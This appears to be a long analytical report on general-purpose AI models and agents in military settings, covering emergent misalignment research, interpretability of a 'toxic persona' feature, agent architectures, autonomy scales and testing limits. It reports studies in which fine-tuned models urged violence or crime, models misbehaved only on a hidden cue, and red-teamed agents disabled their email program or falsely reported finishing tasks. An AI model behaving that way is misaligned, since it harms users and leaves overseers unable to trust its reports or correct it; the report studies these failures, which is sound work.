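The public learned of one recent model's skill at robotics only after its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and showed it formatting legal documents, navigating a government website and building three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results as astonishingly good after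 five iterations. OpenAI may have known about this ability earlier, so the episode is better evidence that customers can miss a model's abilities than that developers can.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) went further by putting language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The test has ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

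OpenAI's models have improved quickly at operating real robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task thirty times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6.2 Astra beats the robotics models again") reports that average success rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

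How well a model controls a robot also depends on what connects the two. In its experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller. It reported that no frontier model at the time could control a humanoid without such a controller. An engineer who examined only the weights would therefore lack some of the information needed to judge what the model can do, since the same weights can fail with one set of controls and succeed with another.

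*Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most when safety is critical. Still, a model that an army bought to summarise reports could also turn out to be able to operate a robot passably.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Developers routinely fine-tune a finished model, which means they continue its training on a few thousand examples of the work they want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a single job can change its behaviour far outside that job, so it is not a sure way to make a broad model narrower.

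Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It advised users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. Matched models trained on secure code did not show the effect. The researchers named it emergent misalignment, "misalignment" meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

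How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it is still high for a model whose extra training was entirely about code.

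Training a model on bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, just as training it on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found this effect in every field. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. The researchers also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

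Later work found the effect much less uniform. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered that it would end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

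Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven training runs in which it appeared, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Early stopping worked less well when the training data was closer to the behaviour they were measuring. Training on reckless medical advice raised misalignment scores in all 12 models, and early stopping could not prevent this without a larger loss of task performance.

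Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 training sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions from the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which gives the increase as a share of the room left for it. If a model deceives in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of the higher figure may reflect lost competence, since that model also did worse on ordinary tests. The near-zero figure may have a dull cause too, because the fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched.

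Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. But none of their models had more than 70 billion weights, and most of their training sets contained something other than insecure code. The models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions. But their discrimination score rose by 0.18, a change that a tester relying on those questions would have missed.

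Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced the effect in one 14-billion-weight model, and then training it on about 40 examples of good financial advice appeared to remove the effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. A contractor should be wary of any promise that a little corrective training will fix such a model.

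The evidence suggests that narrow training can have broad effects, depending on the model, the data and how long training lasts. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users. They did not test this case, but it is plausible enough to be a reason to check a military model on subjects its extra training did not cover, using more than one set of questions.

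Even that may not be enough. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which some attempts to correct the misbehaviour produced models that passed the standard questions and misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular cue. These experiments concern how a model tends to behave, not what it is able to do. GPT-4o could presumably have written a villain's lines before fine-tuning, but training on insecure code made it do so without being asked.

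### What interpretability can recover

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. Wang and colleagues, for example, identified a specific internal change behind much of this behaviour.

When GPT-4o processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list from one middle layer as a sum of a few simpler parts:

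activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ (plus a constant)

Each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at that moment. Of the about 2.1 million features, nearly all have a strength of zero at any one time, which makes the few active ones easier to study.

The researchers put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it would start to misbehave, and subtracted features from the misaligned models to see whether those models would stop misbehaving. Ten features had strong effects in both directions.

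The strongest was one that they called the "toxic persona". The texts that activated it most were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This suggests an explanation for why fine-tuning on bad car advice led a model to suggest bank robbery. The model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its first training texts, including villains, who might give bad car advice. Fine-tuning on such advice strengthened the villain character, which would also suggest robbing a bank.

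The feature also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment questions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in models that had behaved well. They also searched a million web documents for texts connected to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Even so, Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested. Some researchers put more weight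 on the intentions that the training data implies, and others on the training process.

This is real progress, but it falls well short of an inventory of a model's abilities. Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably produced it. They could also compare the model with a version from shortly before the change. They call this a relatively straightforward case. An army has no such questions to start from when it checks a model for abilities that nobody has thought of.

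The method can find candidate features from the training examples alone. The toxic persona was still among the 100 features whose activation rose most on those examples. The researchers do not know how well they could identify which features cause harm without already knowing what harm to test for. A feature also does not fully explain a single answer, because they only partly understand how features combine to produce behaviour.

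Some of the misaligned models in the 2025 study mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. Written reasoning has since become a less reliable guide, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### The comparison with human intuition

A sceptic may reply that human judgement is opaque too. Carroll describes a soldier whose targeting system flags a building as full of enemy fighters without showing why. The reason might be a pattern of foot traffic. An experienced sergeant might have the same hunch and explain it no better. Armies act on such hunches, so it seems unfair to demand more from software.

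The reply is correct that people often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and that a confident account given afterwards may be wrong. Wood and Rebera treat this as a strength, arguing that good practical judgement cannot be reduced to written rules and that soldiers with well-trained intuition can therefore use opaque systems responsibly. They also hold that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss the reasons not to shoot.

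Wood and Rebera suggest that if this human ability could be put into rules, programmers would probably have coded it into the machines already. This part of their argument is weak, because neural networks do many things that nobody has managed to write down as rules, which is the main reason for training them. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks can learn this kind of judgement. Their argument that a person can take responsibility for a decision, but a machine cannot, is stronger.

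The comparison with people fails mainly because armies know from long experience roughly what a sergeant can do, but they don't know the range of a trained network's abilities. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) offers a more useful comparison with dogs, proposing that people who work with opaque systems in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect.

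A handler cannot ask a bomb-detection dog why it sat down beside a suitcase. They can still work together because the handler knows the dog's habits and limits, which rarely change overnight, and the dog will not turn out to have some unrelated ability. A fixed image classifier is a bit like the dog in this respect. With a general-purpose model, users can see neither the reasons for its outputs nor the full range of what it can do, and the supplier can replace it with a new version next month.

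Ten headquarters that use copies of the same model may all make the same mistake at the same time. This is less likely with ten sergeants looking at the same building, because they will probably have different hunches and one may object.

### Opaque but narrow

Opaque systems are not necessarily general, or on the way to becoming so, because complexity alone does not widen the range of tasks a system can do. If the image classifier had a hundred times as many weights, it would be even harder to understand, but it would still produce only 38 scores. Fine-tuning it on bad labels would make it a worse classifier, but could not make it recommend bank robbery, because it does not produce text.

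The classifier is narrow because of its outputs, and an engineer can confirm that without understanding its weights. This is a much better assurance than a supplier's statement about the product's purpose, but the classifier may still label school buses "rocket launcher" in circumstances nobody has foreseen.

Opacity matters more with a general-purpose model, because nothing comparable in the model itself shows where its abilities stop. An army can limit the model from outside, as with the broad model that is allowed only to sort repair requests. An engineer can check line by line that the software around the model discards every other output, but this limit lasts only until somebody connects the model to another tool.

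## How agents turn single-task tools into open-ended systems

Once software connects a language model to tools and runs it in a loop, the resulting agent can do jobs that neither the model nor any of the tools could do alone.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a brigade intelligence officer types "Has the supply column by the river moved since last night?" The agent can search drone video, run an image classifier and look up radar tracks. It works roughly like this:

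1. Software joins the officer's question to the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool and any saved notes, and sends it all to the model as one long text.
2. The model writes a plan: find the column's position last night, find this morning's video of the same place, and compare the two.
3. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a video search with a place and a time. Ordinary software reads the request and runs the search.
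4. The software adds the result to the text. This morning the video shows only fog.
5. The agent saves a note that the river camera is useless in fog.
6. The model reads the longer text and plans again. It now asks for radar tracks.

The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. In symbols, each round does this:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

Here cₜ is the text the model reads in round t, aₜ is what it writes, oₜ is what the tool returns, and the plus signs mean joining texts end to end. Only the text changes from one round to the next. The officer did not ask for radar, and nobody wrote a rule for handling fog.

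*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a working system of this kind, built with the open-source program OpenClaw. The agent's memory is a set of ordinary text files. Some hold its instructions and facts about its owner, and the software sends these to the model on every turn. Others hold daily logs and long-term notes, which the agent can search. When the text grows too long, the software prompts the model to save anything important before compressing the rest. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

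OpenClaw can also start the loop without anyone typing anything. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with whatever needs attention. It can run scheduled jobs too, such as a 7 a.m. briefing.

### Narrow parts, broad system

A headquarters might have three narrow tools. An image classifier labels the vehicles in a photograph, a route planner finds the quickest road between two points, and a tasking interface sends a drone to a set of coordinates. An engineer could describe each tool's function on a single page.

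Programmers have long joined such tools in a fixed order. For example, the classifier spots a rocket launcher, the planner works out where the launcher could drive in the next hour, and the interface sends a drone to watch the road. The combined system does more than any one of its tools, but it is still narrow because it does one job in one way.

A general-purpose model can call its tools in a different order for each request. If an officer asks for a safe route for a fuel convoy, the agent can send the drone over each bridge, use the classifier to look for vehicles blocking it, and use the planner to find a route that avoids the blocked bridges. If the officer asks where an enemy battery will probably go next, the agent can run the planner from the battery's position, as though planning the enemy's move. Nobody built a tool for either job. With three tools, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences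 of ten calls, without counting the different inputs each call could take. Most are useless, but nobody can list in advance the ones that officers' requests will produce.

The tools still limit the agent. It cannot send a drone further than the drone's battery allows, and a wrong label from the classifier will mislead it in every later step. But if one of the tools runs computer code, the agent can make more tools, so a list of the tools it was given is a poor guide to its limits. Shapira and colleagues' agents sometimes got past an obstacle by installing software or writing a small program, although more often they got stuck and needed help.

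Some critics doubt that agents can handle hard problems. Defense One cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each word fragment it produces, and that it cannot avoid making things up when a task needs more computation. For example, a lorry could visit 20 depots in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and no model can compare them all in a one-line answer. Sikka's argument is much weaker against an agent, which can pass the problem to a dedicated route planner. But the agent must recognise that it needs the planner, and agents are not always good at that.

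Companies already sell this kind of coordination for weapons. In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a Californian company, published a film of its Fury software turning a commander's spoken or written goal into actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. In the demonstration TechSpot describes, agents passed commands to the driving and flight-control software already in the machines. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released its drones, one of which blew up an empty truck. According to TechSpot, nobody intervened during the attack, while Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury as keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both can be true if the operator watched without intervening. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together on a test range chosen by the seller, but not how reliably they would do so against an enemy.

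Approving each part separately is not enough, as with Richard and colleagues' planning agents. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Separating Capability from Permission* that agents and tools working together produce behaviour that "cannot be attributed to any single component in isolation".

### Breadth without autonomy, and autonomy without breadth

There are military examples of every combination of breadth and autonomy:

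| | Waits for a person's request | Acts by itself once started |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | An image classifier that labels a photograph when an analyst submits it | A homing munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar that transmits |
| **Broad** | A chatbot that drafts an order when a staff officer asks for one | An agent that checks messages every half hour, searches databases, writes programs and sends email |

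An army can change how autonomous an agent is without changing the range of work it can do, or the reverse. If a person has to approve every tool call, the email-sending agent becomes much less autonomous but can still do the same range of work. Taking away its email and programming tools would narrow that range, but the agent would be no better supervised.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "agency", meaning its capacity to act, which depends partly on the tools available to it. In the paper's civilian example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask its user what to do. Agency is close to breadth but not quite the same, since a chatbot with no tools has little capacity to act even though it can discuss almost any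 subject.

Buyers have a strong reason to combine breadth with autonomy, because an officer who must approve each of an agent's 200 database queries saves little time by using it. A fixed sequence of steps doesn't need such close supervision, since its programmer has already decided what happens next.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user. For an agent that helps a logistics officer write a supply plan, the levels would look like this:

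- At level 1 the officer is an operator. The officer plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps when asked, for example by calculating fuel use.
- At level 2 the officer is a collaborator. Both draft and carry out parts of the plan, and the officer can edit the agent's work or take over at any time.
- At level 3 the officer is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and asks for advice and preferences. The officer can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
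- At level 4 the officer is an approver. The agent works alone and turns to the officer only over something consequential, such as releasing the reserve fuel.
- At level 5 the officer is an observer, who can watch the agent and shut it down in an emergency.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that is separate from its ability. They show how a developer could use the same model and tools to build agents at different levels, all handling the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves.

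The scale allows the "user" to be another AI agent, which is a drawback for armies. An agent that consults a second agent at every step would count as level 2 or 3 even if no person were involved. A military version of the scale would have to specify that the user is a person, and preferably identify which person.

### Ability and permission

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil make a related distinction between what an agent can do and what an organisation allows it to do. This distinction is already familiar in workplaces, where a clerk may know how to sign a contract but still need a manager to sign it.

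An assessor places an agent on two five-level scales, one for capability and one for permission. The capability scale runs from C1, a model or tool that recognises patterns when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. On the permission scale, a person starts every task at A1. The agent gives advice at A2, acts under supervision at A3, and pursues a goal within fixed limits at A4 without anyone checking each step. At A5, people only set policies. The assessor first rates the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level it could have, and then lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

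This procedure is useful because it does not require anyone to decide whether the agent is general. A very capable agent can remain at A2 for years. The assessor must also ask whether people could undo the agent's actions. At A3, actions must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with some other way to limit the harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast a code change, which a programmer can undo, with a command to a chemical plant, which may be irreversible. A strike is also irreversible, so its supervisor would have to rely on prior approval or on limits to the damage.

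The procedure fits office agents better than weapons. Zheng and colleagues cap a C1 system at A1 in their table, assuming that a simple system will do only small tasks for someone who can correct the results. A homing munition has roughly C1 abilities, since it recognises and follows a signal. Yet nobody has to approve its choice of target after launch, and nobody can correct the result after impact. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which suits the munition better than their table does. Armies gave simple machines a great deal of autonomy long before any machine was broadly capable, so the cap describes what a cautious company would allow rather than a technical limit.

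### Agents that do not know when to stop

At Feng and colleagues' fourth level of autonomy, an agent works alone until it reaches a situation that needs approval. This is safe only if someone can list all such situations beforehand or the agent recognises them when they arise.

Shapira and colleagues studied how agents behave with very wide permissions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to confuse, trick and break six OpenClaw agents. Four of the agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, with access to email, a chat server and long-term memory, and could run almost any command.

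Shapira and colleagues placed their agents on a six-level scale of autonomy that Reuth Mirsky, a co-author, had published in 2025. The scale runs from no autonomy at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. The researchers judged that their agents were at level 2. The agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files, but could not reliably recognise when a situation exceeded their competence.

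One agent was trying to keep information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its whole email program instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a job when the state of the computer showed that they had not. If an agent in a headquarters behaved similarly, a commander could be told that a drone's mission had been cancelled while the drone was still flying it.

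People started most of what the agents did, however, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. They rarely used the half-hourly checks or scheduled jobs to keep working towards a goal. Technical faults explain some of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers installed a newer version of OpenClaw. The agents also passed some suspicious emails to their owners and refused some harmful requests. They seem to have asked for help often enough, but not reliably when it mattered.

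The study's eleven main cases were chosen because they were revealing, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. Its participants were trying to cause trouble, and later models may behave better. The adversarial cases are still more relevant to an army than to most offices, because an enemy would also try to cause trouble.

The results also show why armies need to distinguish between the two autonomy scales. Feng and colleagues' scale measures how much the designers leave to the agent, while Mirsky's depends partly on whether the agent can recognize its own limits. A designer can put an agent at level 5 on Feng's scale when it has only reached level 2 on Mirsky's. The agent would then work unsupervised and be unable to tell when it needed supervision.

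### The hostage in the truck

In an example from *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), several trucks are driving through an area covered by cameras, radar and drones, and a commander says "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one". Davidovic argues that a language-model agent could go through all the sensor data, find that three cameras had picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and answer with a probability and its reasons.

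Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, contrasts this with older data-fusion software, which merges reports from many sensors into one picture. Developers had to program or train its goals in advance. It could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter, but nobody could redirect it mid-operation to look for a hostage. It also needed data in standard formats, with shared coordinates and consistent labels.

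The contrast is strongest for goals and for written or spoken reports. Davidovic is less fair to older software when it comes to numbers, suggesting that such a system would probably just show the reading from the most confident sensor. Engineers have had better methods for decades. Davidovic's own example has a radar that measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera that measures it as 38. If the sensors' typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the standard way to combine their readings is

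v = (v₁/σ₁² + v₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With typical errors of 2 mph for the radar and 4 mph for the camera, the combined estimate is about 43.6 mph, closer to the reading from the radar, which is more accurate. This calculation doesn't need a language model, but the formula cannot interpret a patrol's message about "a small convoy" or start taking blue clothing into account.

According to Davidovic, four features make language-model agents attractive for this work. The features depend on one another, but each lets the agent determine something that people or fixed rules used to determine.

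Initiative means the agent can take further steps without consulting a person. If the pictures of one truck are poor, it can send another drone. It can also judge when to ask for help. In an older system, a programmer might have required a person's input whenever confidence fell below 90 per cent. An agent may remember that tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, and go ahead at a lower confidence. Even if its instructions include an explicit rule about when to ask, the model still has to interpret it.

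Interpretation means making sense of material that is not in a standard format, such as radio transcripts, patrol reports and an officer's notes. An agent might connect a report of vehicles gathering near some trees at dusk with odd heat readings from the night before, and warn of a threat. But its reasoning may contain choices that the commander does not see.

The hostage case can show how much depends on such a choice. Suppose there are four trucks, each equally likely to hold the hostage. A camera has a 60 per cent chance of seeing blue on the right truck and a 10 per cent chance on a wrong one. After one sighting of blue on truck C, the probability that the hostage is there is

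0.6 / (0.6 + 3 × 0.1) ≈ 67 per cent

If three cameras see blue and the agent treats their sightings as independent, the figure becomes 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 3 × 0.1³), or about 99 per cent. But if all three cameras saw the same blue tarpaulin, the extra sightings add almost no information, and 67 per cent is more accurate. A commander who sees only "truck C, 99 per cent" doesn't know that the figure depends on assuming the sightings were independent.

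Goal orientation means that the agent divides a goal into smaller ones and reorders them as circumstances change. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might give itself the tasks of watching the sector, identifying threats and arranging interceptions, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. Davidovic worries that in doing this the model restates what the commander wanted, and may get it wrong. For example, a commander looking for a hostage presumably wants the hostage alive, but the model might leave that out if the commander did not say so.

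An agent with dynamic memory uses its record of earlier events to interpret new ones. A sector that looked safe six hours ago may now seem dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. The agent can therefore give different answers in two situations that look the same to an officer. Davidovic points out that the officer may not be able to tell whether the agent had extra information or made a mistake.

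Davidovic concludes from these features that human judgement cannot have enough effect where such agents fuse data for lethal attacks. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiments. How far it applies today depends on which systems armies have installed. The paper repeatedly uses the example of Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril that merges sensor feeds, recommends actions and can assign tasks to weapons. Lattice uses AI, but Davidovic found no public evidence that it is built around a language model.

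### Plans and actual use

The clearest official plan is the AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Two of its seven "pace-setting projects" are explicitly about agents. Enterprise Agents is for office work, and Agent Network is for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration with military users.

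The memorandum also requires the department to be able to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. An agent can therefore change considerably even if its instructions and tools stay the same, because a new model may combine those tools in new ways.

The department announced the launch of Agent Network on June 25, according to MeriTalk, two weeks before that six-month deadline. Its partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The technology comes from Palantir, which supplies the software behind the Maven Smart System, and from a newer company called Lumbra. At the launch, the department said the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves, which sounds more limited than "kill chain execution". Both statements can be true, because the kill chain also includes finding targets and assessing damage, but it remains unclear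 from them how many of its steps the agents will handle.

The launch of Agent Network does not prove that commanders were already using it. In its announcement, the Department of War promised testing and evaluation "throughout development and fielding". The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes a phased approach that starts with a framework for agents and puts "initial targeting agents" into use within the first year, which could mean as late as 2027. Neither the announcement nor CDAO's description mentions an operation in which a commander acted on the system's options.

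The prize for orchestrators, software that lets one person direct many unmanned vehicles, is also still a development project. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced it on January 13, with awards of up to $100 million. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, runs the prize with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies compete in rounds of increasing difficulty. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the group, asked for software that people can command by stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also wanted the human always to understand what the system is doing and why.

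Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to meet this request, and perhaps the only one. At least some competitors use language models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two of the selected companies. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targets.

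That division of labour is clear for an order such as "send drone four to this grid square". It is less clear for "watch the ridge, but don't let them notice", because a model that turns this into instructions has to decide how high the drones should fly and how close they can get. Whether the model is only translating depends on whether it gives the orchestrator a restatement of the order or a detailed plan.

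On November 19 the department announced that the project had advanced and said it would publish the results once the competition ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department did not announce that combat units had the software.

The evidence that the US military uses agents for office work is firmer. The 60,000 agents that Stanley reported to Congress in May were already deployed, and in June the intelligence security official who spoke to Defense One described enthusiasm for agents and said many offices were starting to use them. However, the 60,000 include simple assistants that may do very little by themselves.

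The evidence on planning comes largely from sources with a commercial interest. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that agents from a programme called Thunderforge support planning at the Pacific and European commands. Its report summarises an item in the trade publication Breaking Defense about an electronic book from Scale AI, an AI contractor. The item also cites a test by an unnamed research organisation, in which planning teams analysed a mission 36 per cent faster than other teams and did work at least as good. The result is plausible, but readers cannot judge it without knowing who ran the test or how many teams took part.

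Cyber operations may be further along. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), an article on the defence news site DefenseScoop, reports that the US Army's cyber command is using more agents in its work on computer networks. One of its task forces has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team made up of agents, with separate ones for jobs such as network analysis, though this does not mean that the team is operating. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, obtained documents showing that the Army is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, but they do not show that an agent has carried out an attack.

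## What tests and simulated crises can show

Engineers cannot read a trained model's abilities from its weights, so armies have to test the system on a sample of cases and infer how it will behave in service. This inference is fairly reliable for software with one fixed job, but much less so for an agent that plans its own steps. Researchers have begun to supplement ordinary tests by putting language models in charge of countries in simulated wars.

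### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers set out this inference in an assurance case. It contains claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing the system, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims.

Suppose an army claims that an image classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of vehicles in video from a particular drone. The army's evidence is a test on 2,000 video clips from a desert range. Its argument is that the clips match the planned operation in camera, height, weather and types of vehicle. If the army then sends the drone over a snowy forest, the argument fails, although the test results are still accurate.

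Richard and colleagues think the weak part of assurance cases for agents is the argument linking the evidence to the conclusion. Testers may complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave the same way in the field.

A bounded purpose makes testing possible because a few cases can stand for many. The earlier air-defence rule, for example, sounds an alarm for any object that is fast, low and sends no identification signal. An object can meet or fail each of these three conditions, so there are eight kinds of object, and only one should set off the alarm. A tester tries one of each kind, then adds objects close to the limits, such as 249 and 251 metres per second for a limit of 250, because programmers often make mistakes there. Perhaps 20 tests are enough if the program treats all objects of one kind alike, which an engineer can confirm by reading the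 code.

Testers cannot check an image classifier this way, but its job is still fixed, so they can collect many photographs like those it will process in service and count its errors.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record would become very unlikely, meaning a chance below 5 per cent:

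(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. An army that used the system 10,000 times a month could expect up to 30 failures a month. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Even this modest assurance holds only if the trials are independent and resemble conditions in the field. If testers ran ten scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario largely decides the outcome, the 1,000 trials are in effect only ten, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. An enemy also looks for the cases that testers left out, so the cases that arise in battle are not a random sample.

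Reliability is harder to achieve and to demonstrate on long tasks. A chain of 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 99 per cent of such chains to succeed, each step would have to be 99.99 per cent reliable, and testers would need about 30,000 single-step trials without a failure to show it. Running the whole chain 300 times without a failure would take the same number of steps and give better evidence, because an agent's steps are not really independent. The 37 per cent figure could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, since an agent may notice a mistake and correct it.

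### Eight assumptions behind military testing

To find out whether established methods suit agents, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, counting only those for which the document made clear what testers should examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They then identified each method's assumptions about the system under test and compared them with the properties of agents. They also interviewed a dozen experts.

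They found eight assumptions and put them into four groups. Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough beforehand to choose suitable tests. Stability means the description stays true. Composability means tests of the parts are a guide to the whole, and supervisability means a person can act as a check on the system.

| Group | What testers assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
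|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent makes up new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | An agent picks its own sources, and a document it retrieves may contain hostile instructions |
| Specifiability | The list of connected tools and systems is fixed | An agent can gain tools and subagents after approval |
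| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Early differences carry through a run, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour without any update |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | An agent sets itself smaller goals and reorders them |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did alone | Agents send each other free text, which can spread errors or contradict other agents' work |
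| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Opacity, speed and the number of agents all make this harder |

Their example for the first assumption is an agent that assigns units to tasks. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and examine only one, although the second move could lose the battle.

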